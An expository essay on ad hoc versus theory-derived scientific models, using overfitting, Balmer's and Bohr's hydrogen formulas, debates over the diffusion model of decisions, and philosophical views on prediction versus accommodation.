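# Ad hoc models and theory-derived models: when fitting every data point is a warning sign

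## Fit, free parameters, and the difference between an ad hoc model and one derived from a theory

An ad hoc model is a scientific model built for one particular situation and adjusted until it agrees with the data from that situation. To get a theory-derived model, a scientist starts from general principles and applies their rules to the situation. Both kinds can match every measurement, and people disagree about how much such a match is worth. The answer seems to depend partly on the field. In *Quantum Structure in Cognition*, Aerts and Sozzo (2015) use the mathematics of quantum theory to describe how people combine concepts. They observe that psychologists tend to distrust a model that fits everything, while physicists tend to welcome one.

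A model is a description of a situation, or class of situations, that is precise enough to yield values to compare with data. "Tall parents tend to have tall children" is too vague to count, but an equation that gives a child's expected height from the parents' heights is a model. A theory is a set of general principles from which people can build models of many situations. Newton's mechanics is a theory, and a calculation of where Mars will be next March is a model built from it. A framework is a mathematical language in which people can write many models, including models that contradict each other. Probability theory is a framework in this sense. A statistician can use it to express the claim that a coin is fair or that it is loaded, and a run of tosses that counts against one of those claims does not count against probability theory.

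Most models contain free parameters, which are numbers the modeller adjusts to match the data. Fit is how closely the model's values match the data after that adjustment.

### Five noisy points

Suppose a quantity y is always twice x, and someone who does not know this measures y at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with a slightly unreliable instrument. The readings are 2.3, 3.6, 6.4, 7.7 and 10.2. The true values are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so the errors, which statisticians call noise, are +0.3, −0.4, +0.4, −0.3 and +0.2.

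One possible model is a straight line, y = a + bx, which has two free parameters. These are usually set by the method of least squares, which chooses the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the points. Here that gives a = 0.07 and b = 1.99. Another possible model is a fourth-degree curve, y = a + bx + cx² + dx³ + ex⁴. Its five free parameters are enough to fit any five points with different values of x, so it goes through these five exactly.

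| x | True value (2x) | Reading | Straight line | Fourth-degree curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.06 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.6 | 4.05 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.4 | 6.04 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 7.7 | 8.03 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 10 | 10.2 | 10.02 | 10.2 |
| 6 | 12 | (none) | 12.0 | 22.3 |

The curve fits the readings much better than the line, which misses every one by between 0.18 and 0.45. But at x = 6, where nobody has taken a measurement yet, the line gives the right answer, 12.0, while the curve gives 22.3.

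A fourth-degree curve through five evenly spaced points always gives 5y₅ − 10y₄ + 10y₃ − 5y₂ + y₁ as the next value, where y₁ to y₅ are the five readings. In this expression the true values contribute 12 and the errors contribute 1 + 3 + 4 + 2 + 0.3 = 10.3, which together make 22.3. The curve's whole miss is therefore noise, multiplied by coefficients as large as ten. The example is harsh because the errors alternate in sign, which makes every error term positive. But if the errors are independent and of similar size, the curve's typical miss at x = 6 is still almost sixteen times the typical error of a single reading, whereas the line's typical miss is about equal to that error.

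This is overfitting, which means matching the random error in a data set as well as its pattern. It usually makes predictions of new data worse. Each reading is the true value plus an error, so a model that agrees exactly with every reading must have the errors built into it. But a loose fit is not necessarily a good sign. A flat line at 6.04, the average of the readings, fits far worse than the sloping line and also predicts very badly at x = 6. With noisy data, a good model should miss the readings by about as much as the instrument's typical error.

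Data can also be wrong in ways that have nothing to do with random scatter. Francis Crick, who worked out the structure of DNA with James Watson, wrote about this in his memoir *What Mad Pursuit* (1988). Colleagues of theirs had failed to find the alpha helix, a coiled shape common in protein chains, and in an extract in Critical Rationalism's *Francis Crick on the critical method in scientific research* (2012) Crick takes the lesson that one should not lean too heavily on any single piece of evidence. Crick's example was the 5.1 ångström reflection, a feature of the X-ray pictures that turned out to be misleading. Watson went further. According to the passage in Today in Science History's *Francis Crick Quotes on Watson_James*, Watson thought that a good model always leaves some facts unexplained, because "some data was bound to be misleading if not plain wrong", and that anyone who produced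 a theory to fit the lot must have "carpentered" it. (A neater saying on the same theme circulates under Crick's own name. Popik, in *A theory should not attempt to explain all the facts*, found no evidence that Crick said it.)

Watson's remark is a rule of thumb from a field where the data were scarce and hard to read. Where measurements are very accurate, a correct model should fit them almost perfectly, and the interesting question is how the modeller arrived at it. For example, two people arrived at the same formula for the light from hydrogen, 28 years apart, by quite different routes.

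### Balmer's formula

When an electric discharge runs through hydrogen gas, the gas glows only at certain wavelengths, which appear as separate lines through a spectroscope. By the 1880s the physicist Anders Ångström had precisely measured four of these lines, at 656.210, 486.074, 434.01 and 410.12 nanometres (nm). In 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer looked for a simple numerical relation between them.

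Balmer found that the four wavelengths are very nearly 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8 of a single number, 364.56 nm. The fractions look unrelated until one multiplies the top and bottom of the second and fourth by 4, which turns the series into 9/5, 16/12, 25/21 and 36/32. The tops are now the squares of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each bottom is 4 less than its top. So

wavelength = B n²/(n² − 4), with n = 3, 4, 5, 6 and B = 364.56 nm.

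The formula fits four lines with one fitted constant, and its largest error is about one part in 40,000, which Balmer attributed to measurement error. Counting only that constant slightly understates how much was fitted to the data, because Balmer also searched for the form of the expression using the same four numbers, and the parameter count doesn't include that search.

Still, Balmer's formula was not overfitted, because it also closely matched lines he had not used to fit it. For n = 7 it gives a line at 396.965 nm. Balmer knew of no such line, and supposed that either the gas had been at the wrong temperature to show it or the formula did not hold generally. Then a colleague, Professor Hagenbach, told him that the astronomers Vogel and Huggins had measured several more hydrogen lines, some of them in the light of white stars. The formula came within 0.3 nm of all five lines from n =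 7 to n = 11, though its values were always slightly high, and Balmer noted that a constant of 364.5 would fit these measurements better.

Balmer gave no physical explanation for his formula, according to MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive, so nobody could say why it involved the squares of whole numbers or why the constant was 364.56. The formula also didn't show how to calculate the lines of other gases. Balmer wondered whether each element might have its own "fundamental number", but warned that trying to find it without extremely exact measurements of that element's lines would be guesswork. Anyone who wanted a formula for oxygen had to measure oxygen's lines and start again. Balmer's formula was a very good model, but in this sense it was ad hoc.

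Rules that no theory explains can even lead to discoveries. In 1908 the physicist Walther Ritz proposed that adding or subtracting the frequencies of certain known spectral lines gives the frequencies of others. For example, subtracting the frequency of Balmer's first line from that of his second gives the frequency of an infrared line, which Friedrich Paschen had just observed and reported to Ritz by letter. Norton's *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* calls Ritz's rule at this stage "scientifically useful numerology".

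### Bohr's derivation

Bohr (1913), in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, began with the atom. He took Ernest Rutherford's picture of a light electron circling a heavy nucleus and added two assumptions. The electron can stay in certain orbits without losing energy. When it drops from one of these orbits to another, it gives off light whose frequency is the energy lost divided by h, Planck's constant, a number that physicists already knew from the study of heat radiation. A further condition picks out the permitted orbits and numbers them 1, 2, 3 and so on. For an electron of mass m and charge e, the energy needed to pull it away from orbit number τ then works out as 2π²me⁴/(τ²h²). Take the difference between two such energies, divide by h, and the frequency of the light is

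ν = K (1/τ₂² − 1/τ₁²), where K = 2π²me⁴/h³.

To derive Balmer's formula, we set τ₂ = 2, for electrons that fall to the second orbit, and write n for τ₁. Dividing the speed of light, c, by the frequency then gives the wavelength, (4c/K) n²/(n² − 4), so Balmer's unexplained constant B is 4c/K. Ritz's rule also follows, because an electron that falls in two stages gives up the same total energy as one that falls the whole way at once.

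Bohr could now calculate the constant K without using spectral data. Using values of e, m and h from other experiments, he got 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second, while the spectral lines gave 3.290 × 10¹⁵. In Balmer's formula, Bohr's calculated value corresponds to a B of about 387 nm, compared with the 364.5 nm that fits the lines.

This is a poor fit, about 6% out, where Balmer had been out by one part in 40,000. Yet Bohr's number was the one that impressed physicists. Kragh (2010), in *The Early Reception of Bohr's Atomic Theory (1913-1915)*, recounts that Arnold Sommerfeld wrote to Bohr that he remained sceptical about atomic models in general but that calculating this constant was "undoubtedly a great feat". The calculation impressed them because K had no free parameter in it. If the result had been a hundred times too small, Bohr would have had nothing to adjust. He correctly attributed the 6%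 to experimental errors in e, m and h. With modern values, the same expression gives 3.290 × 10¹⁵.

In the same year that Bohr proposed his atom, J. J. Thomson, who had discovered the electron, proposed a rival one with two special forces inside it. He derived the relation h² = π²Cem, where C measured the strength of a force. As Kragh describes it, C had whatever value made h come out right. Thomson therefore used an unknown constant to recover a known one, whereas Bohr derived a spectrum from constants that were already known.

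Bohr knew Balmer's formula while he was working on his theory, and Norton quotes his recollection that everything became clear to him as soon as he saw it. A suspicious reader of the 1913 paper might also question a factor of one half in the condition that picks out the orbits. The factor affects the size of K, and Bohr's argument for it was rather loose, though he added that somewhat different assumptions lead to the same orbits. James Jeans, who presented the theory to British scientists that September, thought the only justification for its assumptions so far was "the very weighty one of success". Since Bohr already knew the formula, reproducing its shape was not much of a test of the theory. Predicting the value of K was a better test, and applying the theory to the next element was better still.

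### Helium, and Fowler's objection

A helium atom that has lost one of its two electrons has, like hydrogen, a single electron circling a nucleus. The only relevant difference in Bohr's calculation is that the helium nucleus has twice the charge. Replacing e with 2e for the nuclear charge changes K to 4K. Nothing else changes, and no parameter has to be fitted to data. A theory's prescription is the part that covers how to build a model for a situation not yet studied. According to Aerts and Sozzo, having a prescription distinguishes a theory from a collection of ad hoc models.

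The astronomer Edward Pickering had already found a series of these lines in the star ζ Puppis, and in 1912 the spectroscopist Alfred Fowler produced them, along with others, in a tube containing hydrogen and helium. Spectroscopists attributed them to hydrogen because a formula like Balmer's fits them if it allows half-integers: K (1/2² − 1/(m + ½)²). Bohr's formula for helium was 4K (1/4² − 1/n²). For odd n, the two formulas are the same, so they fit the lines equally well, and measuring those wavelengths alone, at that level of precision, could not favour one over the other. The disagreement was over which gas emitted the light. Evan Evans, in Rutherford's laboratory in Manchester, began experiments on the question and reported that the results supported Bohr.

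Fowler was not satisfied. If Bohr was right, the constant for ionised helium should be exactly 4 times the constant for hydrogen, but the measured ratio was 4.0016. Although this gap of 0.04% was much smaller than the 6% gap in K, Bohr could not attribute it to experimental errors in e, m and h, because all three cancel out of the ratio.

Bohr replied that his original paper had simplified the problem by treating the electron's mass, m, as negligible beside the mass of the nucleus, M, which amounts to assuming that the nucleus stands still. In fact both revolve around their common centre of mass, and ordinary mechanics accounts for this by replacing m with mM/(m + M). A hydrogen nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, so the replacement lowers hydrogen's constant by 0.054%. A helium nucleus is about four times as heavy as a hydrogen nucleus, so helium's constant drops by only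 0.014%. The ratio of helium's constant to hydrogen's therefore rises from 4 to 4.00163. *The spectrum of He+ as a proving ground for Bohr's model*, a history page from the American Institute of Physics, describes this as agreement to five digits with the laboratory data and adds that Bohr should have included the correction from the start.

Fowler accepted the point but remarked that Bohr had not yet explained the ordinary lines of helium, which come from the atom with both its electrons. Although Bohr's theory gave a clear prescription for one-electron atoms, Kragh notes that the ordinary helium lines remained a problem until quantum mechanics replaced the theory in the 1920s.

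### Ad hoc models and ad hoc hypotheses

An ad hoc hypothesis is an assumption that someone adds to a theory only to save it from a result that contradicts it. An ad hoc model is a complete description of one situation, with no theory behind it. Balmer, for example, had no theory to save. Someone might object that Bohr's reasoning was ad hoc because he changed his formula after it failed and then it fitted, but that complaint is about ad hoc hypotheses, not ad hoc models. Even a theory with an excellent prescription can acquire ad hoc hypotheses as it ages.

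An ad hoc hypothesis might have been that helium nuclei, for unknown reasons, increase the constant by a factor of 1.0004, and it would have fit just as well. Bohr instead dropped a simplification that the mechanics he was already using did not allow, and the size of the correction depended only on masses. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, in his 1970 essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, finds the same kind of step in Newton, who first worked out the orbit of a single planet around a fixed sun. That model broke Newton's third law, which requires the planet to pull on the sun too, so he replaced it with one in which both revolve around their common centre of gravity. Newton made this change without any observation prompting it. Bohr made his after Fowler prompted him, but the mechanics still determined what the correction would be, as it had for Newton.

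The correction was also useful for problems other than the one that prompted it. In 1914 Fowler used it to calculate from the measured lines that a hydrogen nucleus weighs 1836 ± 12 times as much as an electron. Bohr realised that atoms of the same element with different nuclear masses should have slightly shifted lines. Harold Urey, George Murphy and Ferdinand Brickwedde discovered deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, through such a shift in 1932, and Kragh (2013), in *The many faces of the Bohr atom*, writes that Bohr's old theory directly guided the discovery. An unexplained factor of 1.0004 for helium probably would not have led anyone to deuterium.

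### Five views of what fit is worth

The strengths of each kind of hydrogen model are fairly easy to see, partly because the outcome is now well known. When a theory is new, or covers something as variable as human judgement, scientists have to rely on more general views about what a good fit is worth, and five of these compete. One is that a good fit proves little unless some possible results of the experiment would have counted against the theory. Another is that only data that were not used to build a model can confirm it. Many statisticians prefer to measure a model's flexibility, the range of possible data it could fit with different parameter values, and penalise the model accordingly when comparing it with rivals. Defenders of ad hoc models reply that a model made for one situation is often the best that science has, and that it can be useful without any theory behind it. Aerts and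 Sozzo, who take the view most favourable to a perfect fit, hold that a general theory should be able to fit all the data in its field and that doing so counts in its favour.

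## The view that a good fit proves little unless the theory could have failed

Psychologists often support a theory by adjusting its free parameters until its curve lies close to the data, and then plotting the two together. Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), called this practice a mistake. Such a graph shows that the theory can produce the observed result, but not whether it could have produced the opposite result just as easily.

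A fourth-degree curve can pass through any five readings, so its perfect fit to the five noisy points is no reason to believe that y depends on x in that way. The straight line could have failed to fit. If the readings had been 10, 2, 7, 7 and 1, no choice of a and b would have brought it close to all of them. Its small errors on the actual readings are therefore some evidence that the relation is roughly straight.

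### What a graph of theory and data leaves out

Roberts and Pashler argue that a good fit is persuasive only if the reader knows what the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data exclude those outcomes, and how likely those outcomes were in the first place. For example, a theory of memory might rule out people remembering more words after a month than after a minute. Nobody expects that result anyway, so nearly every rival theory passes the same test.

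They drew part of the argument as a diagram with four panels. Each panel is a graph of two things that an experimenter might measure, so each point on it is a possible result. A shaded region covers the results that the theory could fit with some setting of its parameters, and a dot with error bars marks the actual result and its uncertainty. The dot lies inside the region in all four panels, so the theory fits equally well in each. In two panels, the region is so large that almost any result would have fallen inside it. In another, the region is small but the error bars stretch far beyond it, so the true value could easily lie outside. The result gives the theory real support only in the remaining panel, where the region is small and the error bars are short.

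The larger the region of possible results a theory can fit, the less a good fit supports it. Suppose a reader gives a theory a 50% chance of being true and expects a true theory to fit the data 95% of the time. Suppose also that the theory could fit 90% of the results that might occur if it were false. By Bayes' theorem, a good fit should then raise the reader's confidence from 50% to only 51%. If the theory could fit just 5% of those results, the same fit should raise it to 95%.

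Karl Popper had already made falsifiability the mark of a scientific theory, and the psychologist Paul Meehl had spent decades urging colleagues to make riskier predictions. Roberts and Pashler added that they knew of no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress. Roberts repeated this in a later post on Science 2.0, where he also wrote that people still use good fits to support theories. Their historical claim is weaker evidence than the logical argument, because it depends on how thoroughly they searched and what they counted as progress.

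### Three models with many free parameters

Roberts and Pashler took three examples from the journals. The first was a model of the Stroop effect, which is people's difficulty in naming the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green. Jonathan Cohen, Kevin Dunbar and James McClelland had simulated the effect in 1990 with a small neural network that had about a dozen adjustable quantities, such as its learning rate, the amount of noise and the strength of attention. They fitted the network to six data sets, changing some of these quantities between sets, and concluded that it is more useful to think of automatic behaviour as a matter of degree than as all-or-none. The fits support that conclusion only if the network could not also have matched the data that an all-or-none process would produce.

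Another example was a theory of how goldfish learn to avoid an electric shock. It attributed some of their responses to fear and others to reinforcement, using three equations and six free parameters. Its proposers fitted it to four experiments and judged from the good fit that it was worth developing further.

The largest of the three was a 1993 model by Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe of how teenagers come to kiss, pet and have intercourse for the first time. It treats these behaviours as spreading by contact with other teenagers, much as an infection does. It has eight equations and twelve free parameters, and its main support was that it fitted survey data on teenagers of different ages. Part of that fit was guaranteed, because the share of a fixed group who have ever had intercourse can only rise or stay level with age, so any sensible theory will produce a rising curve. To support contagion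 in particular, the curves would need a feature that other explanations, such as physical maturity, could not reproduce.

*Comment on "Social contagion, adolescent sexual behavior, and pregnancy"* praised a later version of the model as a source of new hypotheses and found its dynamics reasonably realistic, but objected that it lacked a well-developed statistical framework. This objection bears on the error bars in the diagram, because without such a framework it is hard to judge how large a miss has to be before it counts against the model. The comment also objected that the model used only aggregate data and could not include both contagion and differences between individuals.

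Roberts and Pashler recommend a different procedure for testing a theory with free parameters. The researcher first works out how the theory limits the possible outcomes across the whole range of parameter values, not only the best-fitting ones. Any consequence that holds for all of these values is a parameter-free prediction. The researcher then assesses how firmly the actual results agree with those limits, and whether plausible alternative results would have broken them, allowing for the variability of the data. A theory with many free parameters can still do well if its main predictions hold whatever values the parameters take.

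Rodgers and Rowe replied in 2002, in a comment titled *Theory development should begin (but not end) with good empirical fits*. They considered a good fit a proper first step for a new theory, to be followed by stricter tests, and gave examples of lasting theories that had begun that way. Roberts and Pashler answered that a fit means something only if the theory could plausibly have failed to fit. They thought the examples from outside psychology met this condition, because it was clear what those theories ruled out, but that the examples from psychology had various flaws.

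Rodgers and Rowe are right that a theory that cannot match the existing data under any setting of its parameters is probably not worth a new experiment. But fitting is useful as a first filter only if some theories fail it. A theory with enough flexibility will pass whether or not it is true, and the person who fitted it may not know whether it is that flexible.

### How the diffusion model works

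The diffusion model, introduced by Roger Ratcliff in 1978, describes quick choices between two options, such as whether a patch on a screen is bright or dark. It assumes that a person gathers noisy evidence over a fraction of a second and responds when the total reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer. The total drifts toward the correct boundary on average, but random fluctuations can carry it to the wrong one and produce an error.

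The main parameters have a psychological meaning. The drift rate, v, is the average speed at which evidence builds up. The boundary separation, a, is how much evidence the person requires before answering. Another parameter is the time taken by everything except the decision, such as seeing the patch and pressing the key. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, illustrate how experimenters can influence these parameters separately. Harder stimuli lower the quality of the evidence, while instructions to be fast or accurate change how much evidence a person requires.

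In the simplest version, the evidence starts halfway between the boundaries. Let s be the strength of the random fluctuations, which modellers usually set at 0.1 to fix the scale, and write E for e^(−va/s²). Then

probability of a correct answer = 1/(1 + E)

average decision time = (a/2v) × (1 − E)/(1 + E).

The table applies these formulas to an easy and a hard stimulus under two instructions and adds 350 milliseconds (ms) for everything except the decision.

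| Stimulus and instruction | Drift rate v | Boundary separation a | Correct answers | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, be fast | 0.2 | 0.07 | 80% | 456 ms |
| Easy, be accurate | 0.2 | 0.10 | 88% | 540 ms |
| Hard, be fast | 0.1 | 0.07 | 67% | 468 ms |
| Hard, be accurate | 0.1 | 0.10 | 73% | 581 ms |

Five parameter values produce the eight results in the last two columns. If a modeller raises a to explain why people slow down when told to be accurate, the model also predicts a specific gain in accuracy and a larger slowdown for the hard stimulus than for the easy one. The same parameters determine the whole distribution of response times, which always has a longer tail on the slow side.

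This simple version wrongly predicts that errors take exactly as long as correct answers. In experiments, errors are sometimes slower and sometimes faster. Ratcliff therefore let the drift rate vary from trial to trial, even for the same stimulus. Suppose that, under instructions to be accurate, the drift rate is 0.2 on half the trials and 0.1 on the other half. Most errors then come from the trials with the lower rate, which are slower, so errors take 569 ms on average and correct answers 559 ms. Variation in the starting point has the opposite effect, because evidence that starts near the wrong boundary tends to reach it quickly. These additions are reasonable, since people do not take in a stimulus the same way every time. They also make the model more flexible, and critics later focused on them.

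### Ratcliff's real and invented data

Critics of models like this usually complained that a modeller can fit anything with 8 or 16 parameters. In 2002 Ratcliff answered Roberts and Pashler directly by fitting the diffusion model to a new experiment and then trying to fit it to plausible results he had made up.

In the experiment, three students judged whether patches of black and white pixels were bright or dark. The patches had six levels of brightness and three display times, from 50 to 150 ms, and the students alternated between blocks in which they tried to be fast and blocks in which they tried to be accurate. That made 36 conditions, with roughly 10,000 trials from each student.

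Ratcliff's version of the model had 19 free parameters, fitted to 396 independent numbers. Twelve of the parameters were drift rates and corrections for a bias toward one answer, which set the accuracy in each condition but did not affect how response times varied with accuracy. The shape of that relation, for both fast and slow responses, depended only on the boundary separation and on how much the drift rate and starting point varied between trials. Of these, only the boundary separation could change with the instructions. When Ratcliff also let the non-decision time change, the best-fitting values were 333 and 343 ms, close enough that a single value would do.

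The model reproduced the general pattern of response times and accuracy well, but not perfectly. Ratcliff measured the misfit with the chi-square statistic, which should be near 377 if the model is exactly right. The values for the three students were 754, 2,535 and 2,089, so a strict statistical test would reject the model for all of them. With 10,000 trials per person, even small faults in a model become visible, and few psychologists would abandon the model for failing such a test. Ratcliff also had to add two parameters, one for stray responses and one for variation in the non-decision time, because the model missed the data significantly without them.

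For the invented data, Ratcliff drew up eight patterns by hand, each with several levels of difficulty, and let only the model's drift rate differ between levels. The model failed on seven. It could not fit response times that followed a symmetrical bell curve, response times with an extremely long tail, or data in which accurate responses were very slow and inaccurate ones very fast. It also failed when harder stimuli delayed all responses by the same amount, because in the model a lower drift rate delays slow responses much more than fast ones. It fit only the pattern with exponentially distributed response times, where the distribution rises abruptly and then tails off.

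Ratcliff then made up data for two comparisons between instructions to be fast and to be accurate. The model failed to fit either one when only its boundary separation could change between instructions. In one comparison, the instruction to be accurate added a constant delay to every response.

This is a good answer to the charge that the model can fit anything, because the failures came from the model's structure and adjusting the permitted parameters could not remove them. It answers less completely whether *plausible* results would have contradicted the model, because Ratcliff chose the patterns. For example, psychologists already knew that response times have a long tail on the slow side, so hardly anyone would have expected a symmetrical bell curve. Ratcliff also acknowledged that in any single condition the model can almost always match the accuracy and the average times of correct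 answers and errors. The constraint comes from fitting several conditions together while holding most of the parameters fixed.

One pattern the model could not fit had appeared in experiments where people judge which of two items they saw more recently. Harder judgements shift the whole distribution of response times, and changes in drift rate alone cannot reproduce this. Ratcliff mentioned these experiments but did not treat them as a refutation. He described the patterns the model could not fit as absent from real data "within the scope of application" of the model. A psychologist can reasonably argue that judging recency involves a longer search through memory, which the diffusion model was never meant to cover. But researchers have to set that scope before the data come in, or they can always place a result that contradicts the model outside it.

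### Jones and Dzhafarov's proof

Twelve years later, Jones and Dzhafarov (2014), in *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time*, asked what remains of these constraints if the trial-to-trial variation can take any form. Modellers usually assume that drift rates follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Jones and Dzhafarov proved that without such a restriction the diffusion model can match any pattern of choices and response times. The same holds for a related model, the linear ballistic accumulator, in which evidence rises at a steady rate within each trial.

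For example, suppose an experiment gives the absurd result that people answer "bright" after exactly 400 ms on 30% of trials and "dark" after exactly 700 ms on the rest. Suppose also that everything except the decision takes 300 ms, each boundary is 0.05 units from the starting point, and random fluctuations are negligible. A drift rate of 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 toward "bright" takes the evidence to that boundary in 100 ms, and a drift rate of 0.05/0.4 = 0.125 toward "dark" takes it to the other in 400 ms. To fit the data perfectly, the modeller only has to assume that the first drift rate occurs on 30% of trials and the second on 70%.

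Anyone can repeat this for a real set of responses by assigning a drift rate to each response time. The distribution of drift rates is just the data in another form, so it would have fitted whatever the participants had done.

Jones and Dzhafarov also considered the rules about which parameters an experimenter's changes may affect, such as Ratcliff's rule that only the drift rate depends on the difficulty of the stimulus. If the distributions are unrestricted, the only one of these rules that excludes any results is the rule that instructions to be fast or accurate do not affect the drift rate. Jones and Dzhafarov considered that rule questionable, because people who are trying to hurry may well attend to the stimulus differently, which would change the quality of their evidence.

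They concluded that the models are testable because of details like the bell curve, which researchers usually regard as technicalities, and not because of the idea that people accumulate evidence until it reaches a boundary. If so, a good fit by the diffusion model supports that idea much less than it appears to.

Two groups of modellers replied in the same year. Heathcote, Wagenmakers and Brown, in *The Falsifiability of Actual Decision-Making Models*, agreed that some of the assumptions needed more scrutiny but did not find the proof surprising. They pointed out that a model can fit anything if its parameters have arbitrarily flexible distributions, and that for this reason such models "have never been proposed in over half a century" of research on decisions. They also rejected the conclusion that existing models succeed because of assumptions about distributions. The models psychologists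 actually use specify those distributions, and data can contradict them.

Philip Smith, Ratcliff and McKoon argued more specifically, in *The Diffusion Model Is Not a Deterministic Growth Model*, that the versions that can fit anything contain little or no diffusion. In the standard model, response times differ mainly because of random fluctuations within each trial. Variation between trials has a smaller effect, making errors faster or slower than correct answers. Jones and Dzhafarov's construction makes the fluctuations negligible, so variation between trials produces nearly all the differences in response times. With strong fluctuations, no distribution of drift rates could make every "bright" response occur at exactly 400 ms.

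The mathematics was not really in dispute. Heathcote and colleagues are right that Ratcliff tested an actual model, which could have failed his tests. Smith, Ratcliff and McKoon also identify a restriction that follows from the psychological idea that evidence is noisy from moment to moment. But this idea restricts the model only if the fluctuations are large compared with the drift, and setting s at 0.1 does not guarantee that. A modeller who moves the boundaries a hundred times further apart and multiplies the drift rates by a hundred can make the fluctuations almost irrelevant without changing s. The defence works only if the theory includes the claim that most of the variability arises within trials.

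### Which assumptions belong to the theory?

Ratcliff chose some of the distributions in the model for convenience. In earlier versions the starting point followed a bell curve, which occasionally put it outside the boundaries, so in 2002 he replaced the curve with a uniform distribution, where all values in a range are equally likely. He also made the non-decision time uniform, for simplicity. Neither choice came from a new idea about how people decide. If the fit had depended heavily on either choice, it would have been odd to count that fit as support for the theory that people accumulate evidence.

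Heathcote and colleagues judge the model by whether it makes correct predictions as a whole. Jones and Dzhafarov, in a further reply, maintained that researchers also need to know which assumptions produce which predictions, so that they can tell what an explanation depends on and apply it to other situations. Both can be right, because they are judging different things. A researcher can use the complete model to predict how quickly students will classify patches of pixels without asking which part is responsible, but needs to know which parts to keep when building a model of a new task.

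Psychologists have the same disagreement over how to choose between models. Danielle Navarro argued in 2019 that researchers who rank models by a numerical measure of performance are essentially selecting them by their ancillary assumptions, the details a modeller adds to make a theory precise enough to calculate with. Navarro's worry is that a good theory could lose because of a poorly chosen detail. Evans (2020), in *What factors are most important in finding the best model*, replied that treating some assumptions as separate from the core explanation is a slippery slope toward an infinitely flexible model. Someone who can replace any detail after a failure can rescue even a bad theory from every result.

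Assumptions about measurement raise the same difficulty. In *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which people do worse at a game after drinking coffee. Most people would probably suspect that the coffee made the players jittery and that the game was a poor measure of alertness, rather than conclude that coffee does not make people alert. That explanation could well be true, but a stubborn defender of the theory would offer it too.

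*Zooming in on what counts as core and auxiliary* follows this problem through research on visual working memory, the ability to keep in mind for a few seconds what one has just seen. On an all-or-none theory, a person either remembers an item or has no information about it and guesses. On the rival view, memories vary in strength. An experiment with 23 people had favoured the all-or-none theory, although other kinds of task had not supported it. Christopher Donkin and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 90 people, then ran another version with over 2,000 trials per person. Both results favoured the all-or-none theory. All three experiments varied the number of items that people had to remember. When Donkin and colleagues kept that number constant in a further experiment, the evidence for the all-or-none theory disappeared. Neither theory requires an experimenter to vary the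 number of items, yet which theory the results favoured seems to have depended on it.

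## The view that data used to build a model cannot also confirm it

After an experiment, a psychologist can usually adjust some detail of a model to fit the results. Philosophers call this accommodation. Predictivists think it supports a theory less than a successful prediction does, and the strictest think it gives no support at all.

The dispute goes back to the nineteenth century. William Whewell argued that a theory that correctly predicted a surprising result had to be true, because it could not have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that successful predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and that it was strange for scientific thinkers to give them much weight (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, 2018).

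### Popper, Lakatos and Zahar on ad hoc changes

Karl Popper held that the more possible observations a theory rules out, the more information it gives about the world. Bohr's original theory, for example, ruled out every ratio between the helium and hydrogen constants except exactly 4. A theory with a separate adjustable factor for each element would have ruled out no ratio, so nobody could have used it to predict the constant for helium.

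Popper called an assumption ad hoc if someone introduces it to explain a particular difficulty and no one can test it independently. Adding such an assumption makes the theory compatible with the awkward result without ruling out anything new, so the theory rules out less than before. Unlike most predictivists, Popper thought that no evidence, including successful predictions, could make a theory more probable. He thought scientists could accept a theory for the time being if it passed a risky test.

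Imre Lakatos thought that scientists should judge a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. Its supporters keep a hard core of central claims and adjust a "protective belt" of other assumptions when results conflict with their predictions. Lakatos allowed these adjustments, but judged each one by whether it predicted some new fact and whether the new predictions came true.

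In 1973 Elie Zahar, working with Lakatos's scheme, separated three senses of "ad hoc". A hypothesis is ad hoc₁ if it has no new consequences compared with the theory it replaces. It is ad hoc₂ if none of its new predictions has been confirmed, either because they failed or because nobody has tested them yet. These two senses match Lakatos's questions. A hypothesis is ad hoc₃ if it changes the auxiliary assumptions in a way that goes against the spirit of the programme. An example comes from chemists who believed that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When they learned that some substances gain weight as they burn, one proposal was that phlogiston has negative weight, which nothing else in their chemistry suggested.

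Bohr's correction for the motion of the nucleus was neither ad hoc₁ nor ad hoc₃, but it was ad hoc₂ until 1932, when its prediction about heavy hydrogen was verified. A hypothesis can therefore stop being ad hoc₂ without changing, so the label describes the state of the evidence more than any fault in the hypothesis.

### From new facts to unused facts

Popper and Lakatos at first counted a prediction as novel only if nobody knew the fact when the theory was put forward. Mercury's orbit makes this hard to accept. By 1915, astronomers had known for more than fifty years that the orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. Einstein's general theory of relativity gave the right figure that year, and physicists regarded this as strong support for the theory. It would be odd if that support depended on whether the theory or the observation came first.

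Zahar and John Worrall therefore proposed that a fact counts as novel for a theory if the scientist did not use it to build the theory. On this view, Mercury's orbit was a use-novel prediction of general relativity, because Einstein did not adjust the theory to fit it.

The philosopher Ronald Giere drew the strictest conclusion from this idea. He argued that if a scientist builds known facts into a hypothesis, those facts could not have refuted it, so their agreement with it is no evidence that it is true.

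This view has simple counterexamples. Colin Howson imagined an urn that holds black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Suppose someone draws a ticket 1,000 times, putting it back each time, and gets black 300 times. The natural hypothesis is that 30% of the tickets are black, give or take three percentage points. The draws suggested this hypothesis, and they are also excellent evidence for it. In Deborah Mayo's example, a teacher adds up the test scores of a class, divides by the number of students, and announces the average. The teacher built this "hypothesis" entirely from the scores, and the same scores prove it.

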